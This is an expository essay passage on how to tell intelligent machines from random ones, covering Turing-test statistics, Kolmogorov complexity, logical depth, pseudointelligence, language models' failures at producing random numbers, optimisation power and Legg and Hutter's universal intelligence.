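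Estimates made with language models roughly agree with Shannon's. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports a figure consistent with one bit per character, and *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) gives 0.77 bits for long-form human prose. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports values within Shannon's bounds when the models were given 100 characters of context, and the figure kept falling slowly as the context grew to about 10,000 characters. Poems were harder to predict than web pages or encyclopedia articles, so a sonnet is slightly weaker evidence against the typist than the same amount of prose.

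The opening of a text is also harder to predict, because the reader has less to go on. "It wouldn't scan" is 15 characters long without its punctuation. But even Shannon's upper estimates for the first 15 characters of a passage add up to only about 37 bits, against 71 for the typist. That difference is a factor of roughly 20 billion in probability.

### Lucky guessers and rare mistakes

Yes/no questions provide much less evidence than free conversation. A machine that answers by tossing a coin has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of getting all 20 questions right on a 20-question test. A perfect score is therefore nearly conclusive evidence against guessing when only one machine takes the test. If a million coin-tossing machines take it, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 61%.

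Somebody who hears only about the winner can be misled. Suppose that one machine in the million always answers correctly and the rest toss coins. The odds that any given machine is the one that always answers correctly start at 1 to 999,999. A perfect score on 20 two-choice questions multiplies those odds by 1,048,576, which makes them about even. Seven more questions would reduce the chance that any of a million coin-tossers gets a perfect score to less than 1%. A judge who knows how many candidates there were can therefore correct for selection by adding a few questions. The same problem arises when one machine takes the test many times and its owner publishes only the best attempt.

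A machine that is wrong on 5% of inputs has about a 4.6% chance of answering 60 randomly chosen questions without a mistake. A perfect score on 60 questions is therefore fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 5%, but it does not show that the rate is zero. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1%, the judge needs a perfect score on about 300 questions, and for 0.1%, about 3,000. A machine that is wrong on one input in a million will almost certainly pass all these tests.

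Detecting a small difference in ability takes many questions. Suppose a judge wants to distinguish a machine that is right 60% of the time from one that guesses and is right 50% of the time. By the usual convention, she accepts a 5% risk of declaring a difference when the machine is only guessing, and she wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. She then needs about 194 questions. She would need about 29 if the machine were right 75% of the time, and about 19,600 if it were right 51% of the time. The number of questions is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the length of the test.

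Shieber's argument from randomly chosen conversations is a calculation of this kind. With his standard of 75% sensible conversations, the upper limit on the chance of a misleading result falls about tenfold for every 37 conversations the judge adds.

### Which rival the evidence excludes

A better choice of rival hypothesis is often more useful than a longer test. One character of ordinary prose provides about 11 decibans of evidence against a typist who picks keys uniformly at random, so a single short reply rules out that typist beyond reasonable doubt. When the test must distinguish 60% accuracy from guessing, one yes/no question provides less than a tenth of a deciban on average, and 194 questions typically shift the odds by a factor of only about 50.

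The typist is also the easiest alternative to rule out. Suppose instead that the machine picks its replies at random from a stock of 200 sensible remarks. One version of PARRY, a 1970s program that imitated a paranoid patient, picked at random from its own stock in this way. Good spelling and grammar are then no evidence of intelligence, because both hypotheses predict them, and the judge has to rely on whether each remark fits the question.

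How much the judge learns depends on what she asks. Suppose a competent speaker gives a fitting reply 95% of the time. If the judge asks "How are things?", perhaps a quarter of the machine's stock remarks would fit, so a fitting reply multiplies the odds that she is talking to the speaker by only 3.8. If she asks about the metre of a particular line, perhaps one remark in 200 would fit, and a fitting reply multiplies the odds by 190. Three fitting replies to questions like the second multiply the odds by nearly seven million, while ten to questions like the first multiply them by about 630,000. The judge can also watch for repetition, since a machine that draws at random from 200 remarks will probably have repeated itself by its seventeenth reply.

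Memorised answers are harder to deal with. A machine that has stored the correct answers to the judge's questions gives the same answers as one that works them out. The likelihood ratio between the two is then exactly one, and more questions from the same list would not change it. This is a practical problem for published benchmarks, because a machine may have been exposed to their questions before the test.

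Shieber describes a six-line program that needs neither luck nor a large memory. It takes part in two Turing tests at once and passes each judge's remarks to the other, like Block's chess player with the two grandmasters. Both judges will find the conversation sensible, and the program could continue for as long as they could. Limits on how much memory could fit in the universe don't rule out this program, because it stores almost nothing. The judges need to make sure that the machine has no one to consult. The example also shows why tests need to be independent, since two simultaneous tests may provide no more evidence than one, or none at all.

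Turing knew that such calculations can mislead. He imagined three intercepted messages that all have V in the 17th place and G in the 18th. He guessed that the odds against a cipher having this as a general rule were about five million to one. But if the letters were random, all three messages would have this pair only once in about 309 million cases, which makes the odds about 60 to 1 in favour of the rule.

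He then called the whole argument "to some extent fallacious" because it assumed only two possibilities. The rule might hold only on that day, or VG might stand for a common pair of letters such as TH. One always had to remember "the possibility of there being other theories not yet suggested". Likewise, evidence with a strength of 10^565 favours a competent writer over a uniform typist, but not over a stock of remarks, a memorised answer or a hidden accomplice.

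*Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* estimates the information in GPT-5's long-form prose at 0.74 bits per character, very close to its estimate for human prose. On these figures, the two are about equally unlike random typing, so the measure doesn't favour a human writer over a language model. Readers may still be able to tell them apart, because equally predictable texts can differ in ways that a reader would notice.

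### What makes a question informative

A question is informative, whether hard or easy, if the hypotheses not yet ruled out predict different answers to it. A judge learns little from asking a famous riddle if the machine could have memorised the solution, but a trivial question about the machine's last remark can reveal that it is using prepared replies.

Questions should therefore be hard to predict. *The flawed Turing test*, an online essay, advises judges to use varied tests and keep them secret, much as machine-learning researchers keep test data separate from training data. Secrecy works only if the range of possible questions is large. Suppose a machine has memorised the answers to half the questions a judge might ask, and the rest are too open-ended to guess. If the judge picks 20 at random, the machine has about a one-in-a-million chance of a perfect score, the same as the coin-tosser.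 If it has memorised 99% of the questions, its chance is about 82%.

Questions that depend on earlier answers make memorising much harder, for the same reason that Block's table has to be so large. If the judge chooses from 100 questions at each turn, five turns require about ten billion stored answers, compared with 100 if the questions are independent. Follow-up questions also let the judge focus on whatever she still doubts. Shieber's figures assume that she chooses conversations independently, and he notes that basing each test on earlier results may, in theory, give a much lower error rate. She must then calculate more carefully, because she needs the probability of each answer given all the earlier ones.

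It also helps if answers are easier to check than to produce. Otherwise the judge needs to be at least as capable as the machine, or an impressive mistake may fool her. For example, which of the numbers 14, 23, 37, 41, 58 and 66 add up to 130? Finding the answer takes trial and error, but anyone can confirm that 23 + 41 + 66 = 130. With six numbers there are only 64 combinations to try, but with 60 there are more than 10^18, and checking a proposed answer still takes at most 59 additions. The judge doesn't have to solve the puzzle herself, because she can pick some of the numbers in secret and announce their total.

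Shieber gives a more elaborate example from computer science, in which a verifier tests a prover who claims to know that two large networks of points and lines have different structures. The verifier cannot easily check this herself, so she tosses a coin to choose one of the networks, relabels its points at random and asks the prover which network the relabelled copy came from. A capable prover can always tell if the structures are different, but can only guess if they are the same, because the copy then matches both networks equally well. The prover cannot foresee the question, and the verifier can easily mark the answer because she knows which network she chose. A prover who was guessing would have a one in 1,048,576 chance of giving twenty correct answers in a row.

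Maguire and colleagues connect this to P versus NP, the open problem of whether, roughly, a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. If it can, many puzzles like the one with the 60 numbers would be easier than they look, and Maguire and colleagues wonder whether any questions are truly hard to answer but easy to check. This is a less serious worry for an actual judge than they suggest. She needs questions that the rivals she is considering cannot answer in the time available, and she can have good evidence of that without a general theorem.

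The greater difficulty is that a question can be unpredictable and easy to mark but still have little to do with intelligence. A short program that tries every combination will solve the puzzle with six numbers faster than any person. In 1947 Turing said that a machine without intelligence would play chess badly "because chess requires intelligence", although he also expected that machines could come to play it very well. Fifty years later IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Maguire and colleagues argue that when a machine beats such a test, people see its limits and look for a harder one. They conclude that nobody can decide in advance that a test is reliable, so tests "must themselves be tested".

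## Measuring pattern in what a machine produces

To mark an answer, a judge needs to know the question and what would count as a good reply. An astronomer who picks up an unknown signal knows neither, so it would help if intelligence left a pattern in the output that anybody could measure without knowing what the output was for. Mathematicians have precise measures of pattern, and the best known separates order from noise very well, but intelligent work is usually neither perfectly ordered nor pure noise.

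### Two strings of 100 bits

A string of 100 ones and a record of 100 fair coin tosses, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, are both strings of 100 binary digits, or bits. A fair coin has the same chance of producing either string, 1 in 2^100. Zenil (2014) points out in *Quantifying Natural and Artificial Intelligence in Robots and Natural Systems* that probability theory alone therefore gives no reason to call the string of ones less random.

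Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a string, does give a reason. A very short program prints 100 ones, and changing one number in it would make it print 1,000. The shortest program for the coin tosses is almost certainly not much shorter than one that contains the whole string and an instruction to print it, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than 2^90 programs are shorter than 90 bits, but there are 2^100 strings of 100 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be printed by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. The exact figures depend on the programming language, but only by an amount that does not grow with the length of the string.

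Random noise therefore scores highest. A 500-character reply from a competent writer contains roughly 500 bits of information, while one from the random typist contains about 2,400, so a high score can't be a sign of intelligence. A low score can't be one either, since the string of ones scores lowest. A score in the middle doesn't work because 50 ones followed by 50 coin tosses would also get one.

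There is also no general way to calculate the score. Suppose a program could calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of any string. We could then write a slightly longer program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one with a complexity above a million bits. This second program might be only a few thousand bits long, yet it would print a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print, which is a contradiction.

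In practice, people estimate complexity with compression software of the kind that makes zip files. If the software shortens a string substantially, the string has a pattern. If it doesn't, there may still be a pattern that the software cannot find. An ordinary compressor would not find the pattern in the digits of π, for example, although a short program can print as many of them as we like.

### Logical depth

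The physicist Charles Bennett proposed a different measure, logical depth, which is roughly the time the shortest program for a string takes to print it. Complexity Explorer, a website of courses on complex systems, describes high-scoring objects as "containing internal evidence of a nontrivial causal history". The 100 ones are shallow because their program finishes almost at once. The coin tosses are shallow too, because their program only copies out a string it already contains.

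A list of the best moves in every chess position would probably be deep. A short program containing the rules of chess and a search procedure could produce it, but would have to run for an enormous time.

Bennett's full definition uses two numbers, because a program that is only a few bits longer than the shortest might run much faster. A string has depth *d* with significance *s* if every program that prints it in fewer than *d* steps can be compressed by at least *s* bits. According to *what increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012), the second number keeps the measure stable and allows a proof of a "slow growth law", under which a fast process that follows fixed rules cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one. A fast process that uses chance has only a low probability of doing so, which makes the lucky typist very unlikely to type anything deep.

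Logical depth improves on Kolmogorov complexity, but it is also impossible to compute in general, because it depends on how far programs can be compressed. One response is to define depth for weaker machines. Doty and Moser, in *Feasible Depth*, do this for machines with a fixed amount of memory and for programs with limited running time. They prove that trivial and random sequences are shallow in both versions, and that the slow growth law still holds. However, their results concern infinite sequences, and a judge has only a finite record.

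Even if a judge could measure a text's depth, the result would reflect the text's history, which may have little to do with the machine that delivered it. A photocopy of a deep proof is as deep as the original. Depth can also arise without thought. A crude search through every chess position would produce a deep list, and natural selection may produce deep DNA sequences. A reply such as "It wouldn't scan" is too short to be deep, however much thought went into it.

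### Messages that look like noise

An observer can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss an intelligent message as noise. Compression software shortens a message by removing patterns, so a perfectly compressed message has no patterns left and looks random to anyone who doesn't know how to unpack it. In 2004, Michael Lachmann, Mark Newman and Cristopher Moore showed that a message sent as efficiently as possible by electromagnetic radiation, such as radio waves or light, is similarly indistinguishable from the glow of a warm object to a receiver who doesn't know the format.

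Encryption has the same effect. Suppose the sender tosses a coin for each bit of a message and reverses the bit if the coin lands heads. A receiver with a list of the tosses can recover the message, but to everyone else each encrypted bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The second string above, produced by 100 coin tosses, could also be the 100 ones of the first string encrypted this way, and no measurement of the second string would reveal it.

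A pseudorandom generator is a fixed rule that turns a short random string (the seed) into a much longer string that looks random. If a generator turns 128 bits into a million, its output has low Kolmogorov complexity, because a program that produces it needs to contain only the rule and the seed. But a compressor would not shorten it. An observer with unlimited time could try all 2^128 seeds to see whether one produced the same million bits. A match would almost never occur if the bits came from real coin tosses. Trying every seed would take about ten trillion years at a billion billion seeds a second.

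Whether a machine's output can pass for chance depends on the observer's computing power. *Pseudointelligence* (Murty, Paradise and Sharma, 2023) illustrates this with a coin toss that decides who starts a game, in which Tessa tosses and Obi calls. The same toss is random enough to be fair if Obi can only watch the coin, but not if he has sensors that measure the start of the toss and a computer fast enough to predict how the coin will land.

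The formal definition uses distinguishers, which are procedures that examine a string and either accept or reject it. A source is ε-pseudorandom against a class of distinguishers if, for every distinguisher in the class:

|P(accepts a string from the source) − P(accepts a truly random string)| < ε

For example, a distinguisher that accepts 51% of the strings from the source and 50% of truly random ones has a gap of 0.01. Computer scientists usually take the class of distinguishers to be all procedures that run in a reasonable time. Nobody has proved that any generator passes all of these tests, and a proof would also show that P and NP are different.

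### Pseudointelligence

Murty and colleagues adapt this definition to language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They define a capability, such as answering arithmetic questions, as a probability distribution over questions and acceptable answers, and use it in place of the random source. An evaluator replaces the distinguisher and sends a series of questions, each of which can depend on earlier answers, before accepting or rejecting. The gap to measure is between the probability that the evaluator accepts the model and the probability that it accepts the capability.

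Suppose an evaluator asks one yes/no question and accepts if the answer is right. It always accepts a respondent with the capability being tested and accepts a coin-tossing machine half the time, so the gap between their acceptance rates is 0.5. If it asks ten questions and requires ten right answers, the gap is 0.999. If it checks only that each reply is a grammatical sentence, the gap between a competent speaker and a machine that draws stock remarks at random is zero. A claim that a model is intelligent is therefore incomplete unless the claimant says which evaluator the model satisfied.

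The full definition is about learning, because Murty and colleagues think of intelligence as the ability to acquire various capabilities. One learner sees examples of a capability and produces a model. Another sees separate examples of the same capability and produces an evaluator to test for it. The first learner's class of models is pseudointelligent relative to the second's class of evaluators if, for every capability on a stated list, the evaluator will probably fail to tell the model from the capability.

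Developers who spend more on models should therefore also spend more on evaluators. It also follows that a model's evaluation of its own answers is not evidence of intelligence if the evaluator comes directly from the trained model. The model and the evaluator need independent examples, or they may make the same mistakes.

Murty and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy with randomness is incomplete. Everyone agrees on what perfectly random bits are, but there is no equivalent standard for intelligence, so somebody has to choose the list of capabilities. They also leave for later work the question of how many examples an evaluator would need to keep up with a given model. A lookup table that covered every question an evaluator could ask would pass. The framework is more useful for stating claims about intelligence precisely than for deciding what intelligence is.

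### Comparing output with input

A random machine ignores its input, so one way to detect it is to measure how much its output changes with the input. Zenil does this by replacing Turing's interrogator with compression software. A tester exposes a robot or other system to a range of stimuli, records what it does each time and compresses the records. The score depends on how much the compressed lengths differ between stimuli, and how fast the differences grow as the system runs longer.

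Zenil wants to exclude both a robot that never reacts and one that behaves at random. Records of the unreactive robot compress to almost nothing, while records of the random one hardly compress at all. In both cases, the stimulus makes little difference to the compressed length, so the robot gets a low score. A robotic arm that repeats one movement in a car factory also gets a low score, unless it reacts to its surroundings.

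However, compressed length is a crude way to detect a reaction. The products of different pairs of eight-digit numbers compress to about the same length, so a machine that multiplied them correctly might appear not to react. A machine that repeated its input would score much higher, because the complexity of its output would vary with that of its input. Zenil also calls this a measure of "programmability", which is a better name because it concerns how far someone can change what a system does by changing its input.

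A more recent proposal also takes account of how much a machine has to store. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, defines intelligence density as:

I = log₂ N / C

Here N is the number of independent outputs a system can give to different inputs, and C is the length in bits of its program and data. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help describe the other more briefly.

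Choi's main example is multiplication. A table of the products of single digits has 100 entries of about seven bits each, or 700 bits in all. The method children learn at school adds to this table about 100 bits of rules for carrying and for splitting numbers into digits, so it needs about 800 bits however long the numbers are. With two *n*-digit numbers there are about 10^(2n) possible questions, so log₂ N is about 6.6*n*.

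| System | C (bits) | log₂ N | Intelligence density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table, 10 × 10 | 700 | 6.6 | 0.0095 |
| Table, 100 × 100 | 70,000 | 13.3 | 0.00019 |
| Algorithm, one-digit numbers | 800 | 6.6 | 0.0083 |
| Algorithm, two-digit numbers | 800 | 13.3 | 0.017 |
| Algorithm, 100-digit numbers | 800 | 664 | 0.83 |

(Choi prints 0.00005 for the larger table, but the formula gives 0.00019.) The small table beats the algorithm on single digits because it doesn't need the extra rules. With more digits, the tables get worse and the algorithm gets better. Choi says a system "knows" a subject if its density grows without limit as the questions get larger, while C stays fixed. A circuit for adding numbers fails this test because longer numbers require more parts, so its density stays roughly constant. Block's lookup table has a density of about 10^-400 at 100 words of conversation.

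This gives the answer Block wanted but no argument for it. McDermott, who thinks an enormous table might be intelligent, could ask why its size should count against it. The measure is also not purely behavioural, because C describes the inside of the machine. Someone who sees only the answers can only ask questions too large for any plausible table, as Choi recommends and Shieber had already argued.

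Random machines are a greater problem for Choi. A short description is enough for a device that tosses a coin *n* times, and the device has 2^n possible outputs, so its density is *n*/C and grows without limit. Choi concedes that a true random source "satisfies the criterion technically", and says that correctness must then decide whether the system's output is directed at a subject. This is a large concession, because the original definition makes no reference to correctness. Adding it excludes the coin-tosser at once, but somebody then has to say which answers are correct, and we are back to marking answers. (Choi treats universal intelligence, which also uses Kolmogorov complexity but measures success at goals, as complementary.)

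Choi's treatment of pseudorandom generators is also odd. They score close to zero because each output determines the next, while true random sources pass with scores at the other end of the scale. Yet no practical observer could tell the two apart. A generator that received a fresh seed with each question would arguably pass too, since its outputs would be about as independent as the products of unrelated numbers.

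### People who try to be random

Psychologists have long asked people to make up random sequences. This is hard because a person has to keep track of earlier choices and suppress habits such as counting upwards. Gauvrit, Zenil and colleagues (2017), in *Human behavioral complexity peaks at age 25*, gave five tasks of this kind to 3,429 people aged 4 to 91 and called the experiment "some sort of reversed Turing test". The participants made up 12 coin tosses and 10 rolls of a die, guessed 10 cards, pointed at circles 10 times and filled in a grid of nine squares.

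Ordinary compression software is useless on such short sequences, so Gauvrit and colleagues used a method based on running a huge number of small programs and counting how often each string is printed. A string that many programs print has low complexity. By this measure, the participants' performance peaked at around 25, declined slowly until about 60 and then fell faster. But age explained only about 2% of the differences between people in average complexity, and scores on different tasks were only weakly to moderately related. The average curve resembles those for other mental abilities, but the measure is not a good way to judge one person's intelligence.

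A sequence with a high complexity score may not resemble chance. *A comparative evaluation of measures to assess randomness in human-generated sequences* reports that human sequences had higher average complexity than truly random ones when the researchers applied this measure to short blocks. This is probably because complex short strings tend to use every symbol about equally often, while random strings often use some symbols more than others. The best measures of this type could distinguish human sequences from random ones more than 90% of the time.

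Other habits also distinguish people's choices from random ones. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (Van Koevering and Kleinberg, 2024) reviews earlier experiments and reports that people switch between heads and tails about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a fair coin, and begin more than 80% of their sequences with heads. People also favour certain numbers. In four studies totalling 1,770 people, 28.4% chose 7 when asked for a number from 0 to 9.

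### Language models that try to be random

A language model normally picks each word or part of a word by a weighted random draw, so it has what Turing called a random element. This does not make it good at producing random numbers. Van Koevering and Kleinberg asked Llama 3, a model from Meta, to toss a coin 660 times, varying the randomness of the draw from almost none to the normal amount, and it answered heads every time. Most of the models they tested, however, switched between heads and tails more often than people do.

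These are old models, but work from 2025 and 2026 has found similar failures in newer ones. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) found that large models were at least as biased as small ones. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), Zhao, Du and Wang asked 11 models for 1,000 numbers from each of 15 probability distributions. When a model gave all the numbers in one reply, the median pass rate was 7%. When it gave each number in a separate conversation, 10 of the 11 models failed on every distribution.

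The difference probably arises because a model with access to its earlier numbers can balance them. But a list can contain each digit equally often and still be completely predictable, for example if it repeats the same ten-digit pattern. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, found that one model sometimes repeated a pattern in this way when asked for a long list of random digits.

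In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100 gave 42 in 78% of 200 attempts. When asked for a number from 1 to 10, it gave 7 in 97% of attempts. When the researchers told it not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52% of attempts. The language of the request can also affect the spread of answers. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.5 gave the numbers from −10 to 10 almost equally often when asked in English, but always gave the same number when asked in Chinese.

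Much of the bias comes from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the exact probability that a model would give each number, instead of counting answers. In all 15 models he tested, the probabilities were less even after this training than before. For one version of Google's Gemma 3, 13.5% of the probability would originally have had to move to other numbers to make the spread from 1 to 30 even. After training, the figure was 96.6%, almost the maximum possible, and when the reply had to begin with "Answer:", the model practically always chose 17. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) found the same general effect. It also found that the trained assistants avoided repeating a number in a sequence, as people do.

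### What a failure to be random reveals

When a source fails a test of randomness, we learn that its output has a pattern, but the pattern may take little intelligence to produce. A machine that prints 42 whatever anyone asks would fail most such tests, while a pair of dice would pass them.

Gu and colleagues found that language models could describe the distribution they were supposed to sample from but still failed to sample from it, so ignorance does not fully explain their failures. Given the code of a pseudorandom generator and a seed, all but the smallest of the four models tested worked out the right digit more than 90% of the time without running the code. But when the models had to choose their own seeds, their choices were biased too. They lacked a reliable source of randomness, and access to a properly seeded generator largely solved the problem.

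Acting at random is sometimes the intelligent thing to do. Gu and colleagues told three of Google's Gemini models to guard four computer servers by inspecting one at a time, and to choose each server equally often so that an attacker could not exploit their choices. If the choices are perfectly even, an attacker succeeds 75% of the time. But an attacker who knew the models' habits could succeed between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time by attacking the server they inspected least.

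A machine that rolled a four-sided die and ignored its instructions would play this game perfectly. No measure of pattern could distinguish its record from that of an agent that worked out the best strategy and then rolled a die to carry it out. To tell them apart, a tester would have to change the situation, for example by announcing that one server had been switched off for good. The agent would stop inspecting that server, but the random machine would still choose it a quarter of the time, and would avoid it for 20 turns in a row in only about one trial in 300.

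## Measuring success at goals against random action

The test with the switched-off server works only because the tester knows what the guard is for. Once we know a machine's goal, we can measure how much better it does than a machine that acts at random. Several researchers have based measures of intelligence on this comparison.

### Unpredictable moves and predictable results

In an October 2008 blog post, *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov is better at chess than an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky can't predict either player's moves, but he can predict that Kasparov will win. Similarly, a passenger whose friend is driving her to the airport in an unfamiliar city doesn't know which way the car will turn next, but she knows where it will end up.

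The moves of a player who picks at random are also hard to predict. Another post from the same month, *Expected Creative Surprises*, describes an imaginary chess program. In each position, Yudkowsky estimates how likely Kasparov is to make each legal move, and the program picks a move at random with those probabilities. If the estimates are well calibrated, the program's moves surprise him about as much as Kasparov's would. But the program plays much worse, because it sometimes makes a terrible move that Yudkowsky didn't know enough to rule out. With a 2% chance of a losing blunder at each move, it would blunder at least once in 55% of 40-move games.

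A reader of that post noticed that the random player's result is predictable too, since the player will almost certainly lose to anybody who knows the game. But we can predict that loss without supposing that the player is trying to do anything, because most sequences of legal moves lose to a competent opponent. Very few sequences beat a grandmaster, and we expect Kasparov to find one because we know he wants to win and is good at chess.

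Another reader objected that a pinball bounces unpredictably and still ends up in the hole at the bottom, though gravity isn't intelligent. But if somebody blocks the hole, the ball comes to rest against the barrier, whereas the driver would look for another route if the police closed a road. Reaching the same result in changed circumstances is better evidence of a goal than reaching it once. It isn't strong evidence of intelligence, because a thermostat also keeps a room at 20°C in all kinds of weather.

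### Optimisation power

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky turned the idea into a number. To calculate it, we need a ranking of the possible outcomes according to the machine's goal, and a way of counting them. Then:

optimisation power = −log₂ (share of possible outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

An outcome in the top quarter scores at least 2 bits, and an outcome scores 10 bits if only 1 in 1,024 outcomes is at least as good. In the earlier puzzle with six numbers, only one of the 64 combinations adds up to 130, so a machine that finds it scores 6 bits.

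A machine that picked its combination at random and happened to be right would also score 6 bits, because the score depends only on the outcome, so we need repeated trials. A random picker has at most a 1 in 2^n chance of scoring *n* bits or more. It will solve a puzzle of this size once in 64 attempts on average, but five in a row only about once in a billion. If there are many outcomes and no two are equally good, picking at random still scores about 1.4 bits on average.

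It is less clear how to combine the scores from repeated attempts. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined a puzzle with eight states, ranked from best to worst. A solver that always reaches the best state scores 3 bits each time, so adding up its scores makes it seem more powerful the longer it works. Taking the average avoids this. But suppose another solver reaches the best state once and the second-best state twice, averaging 7/3 bits. It may normally reach the best state and have been unlucky, and three attempts are too few to tell.

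Another reader pointed out that a result can be unlikely under chance and still be evidence for chance. If we know that any optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits, then an outcome of exactly 10 bits shows that no optimiser was involved, even though random action does that well only about once in 1,024 attempts. As with Turing's factor principle, we need the probability of the evidence under both hypotheses.

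The score is also a poor measure of difficulty. Only two strings of ten million bits have no two neighbours the same, so printing one of them scores 9,999,999 bits. Printing a pleasant song of the same length scores less, because there are many pleasant songs, but composing one is much harder than writing the few lines of code that print an alternating string. Yudkowsky answered that the alternating string seems easy only to someone who immediately sees the short program. Somebody who had to try strings at random would find a pleasant song first.

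This is a fair defence of the formula as a measure of how small a target the machine hit, but it confirms that the formula doesn't measure intelligence. Yudkowsky didn't think it did. He defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which requires success at many kinds of task without using excessive resources. One reader remarked that, without these requirements, a village idiot who learnt the password to an enormous bank account would have more optimisation power than Einstein.

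### Random guesses and a good filter

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby had used the same logarithmic measure half a century earlier, and argued that chance could help solve problems. Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, begins by observing that any random sequence contains all the answers if it is long enough. His example is the trigonometric equation cos²x + sin²x = 1, which takes about 73 binary digits to write in a simple code. If we read each molecule's turns to the left or right after a collision as binary digits, the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce the equation more than 100,000 times a second.

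A doodling child might also write the equation, but would just as readily write that the sum equals 2. After learning some mathematics, the child stops writing the wrong versions. "He becomes not more but less productive: he becomes selective," Ashby wrote. He thought that people admire geniuses for generating new ideas, which is easy, when they should admire how well geniuses choose among them.

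Ashby therefore proposed to connect a random source to a device that rejects everything except a solution. He argued that such a machine could outdo its designer, even if critics might object that it can select only what the designer told it to. The designer may be able to say what would count as a solution, and leave the machine to find one among far more possibilities than the designer could examine. Ashby compared this to a man who hesitates between the only two plumbers he knows. Choosing one is a 1-bit selection, and his secretary then makes a 15.6-bit selection by finding that plumber's number in a directory of 50,000. Ashby had built a small machine of this kind, the Homeostat. It took its settings from a table of about 300,000 random combinations, and kept changing them until four needles came to rest in the middle of their dials.

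On this account, a random element does not count against a machine, as Turing's search for the number 81 also showed. The filter distinguishes a problem-solver from a source of noise. But a filter that can judge only complete answers is far too slow for large problems. If an answer has 1,000 parts, each with 100 possible values, trying every complete answer at one a second would take more than 10^1,992 years. Checking each part separately would take at most 100,000 checks, or a little over a day at the same rate. The time a machine takes can therefore be evidence of how it works. A machine that reliably solves such problems in about a day is not guessing complete answers, although it may still be guessing the parts.

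### Universal intelligence

Optimisation power measures success at a single goal. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would cover all kinds of goals and apply equally to people, dogs, robots and chatbots. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Since a machine may not understand instructions, they used rewards to define the goal, as psychologists do with animals.

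An environment, in their sense, is a program that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. The agent's policy, written π, is a rule, possibly with chance in it, that says what the agent does in each situation. Its universal intelligence is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment μ in which the total reward cannot exceed 1. V is the policy's expected total reward in μ, and K is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ in bits. Each extra bit of complexity therefore halves an environment's weight. The formula depends only on behaviour, so Block's table would score the same as a person who gave the same replies.

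An agent that acts at random scores low because it can't exploit even the simplest regularity, though it picks up some reward by accident. Legg and Hutter place it near the bottom of the scale, above only agents that behave as if they were trying to fail.

A small example shows how this works and what can go wrong. Suppose there are only two environments, each with two buttons. In one, only the left button gives a reward, and in the other, only the right button does. Suppose also that the shortest programs for them are 2 and 3 bits long, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/8. Which environment has the shorter program may depend on the programming language.

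| Agent | Score if "left pays" is simpler | Score if "right pays" is simpler |
|---|---|---|
| Always presses left | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Presses at random | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Learns which button pays | about 0.375 | about 0.375 |

The agent that always presses left beats the random agent in one language and loses to it in the other. The learner comes first in both, which might suggest that the choice of language matters only for clearly unintelligent agents.

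Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the problem is much worse than this. Changing the reference machine, or programming language, shifts Kolmogorov complexity by only a limited number of bits, but complexity is an exponent in this formula, so those bits can move nearly all the weight from one environment to another. Someone could choose a language in which the shortest program describes a world that gives high reward while the agent presses left, and no reward ever again once it presses right. An agent that always pressed left would then get almost the highest possible score, while a learner that tried pressing right once would lose nearly everything.

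Leike and Hutter proved that any computable policy without a random element can score close to the top of the scale in this way, and that AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of an optimal agent, can score close to the bottom if it uses a different reference machine from the measure. They concluded that universal intelligence is entirely subjective. The random agent can even score higher than the learner if most of the weight falls on a world in which the learner's first move forfeits all later reward, because the random agent will avoid that move half the time.

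Hibbard (2008) had already argued that the measure is biased unless the choice of reference machine is restricted. Weighting all environments equally doesn't solve the problem either. Hibbard proved a "no free lunch" result for a version of the measure with finite machines. Under such theorems, all strategies do equally well on average over all possible problems. If every sequence of payments is equally likely, a button's past payments don't help predict its next one, and learning is no better than pressing at random. A measure that ranks intelligent agents above random ones therefore has to assume that the world is orderly in some way that its designers specify.

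The measure also has practical difficulties, which Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues list in *Turing Tests with Turing Machines*. The sum has infinitely many terms, nobody can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, and more than 99% of the weight may fall on environments less than 8 bits long. Some of these researchers had designed a more practical version, but its scores did not clearly show the huge difference between people and simple AI programs. They suggest that human intelligence is adapted to a world full of other agents, while programs drawn at random almost never contain any.

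### When the best play is random

Games are one way to include other agents in tests of machines, but in some games nobody can beat a coin-tosser on average. In matching pennies, two players each secretly choose heads or tails. The predictor wins the round if the choices match, and the evader wins if they differ. If either player tosses a fair coin, each will win half the rounds in the long run whatever the other does, so the coin-tosser neither gains nor loses on average.

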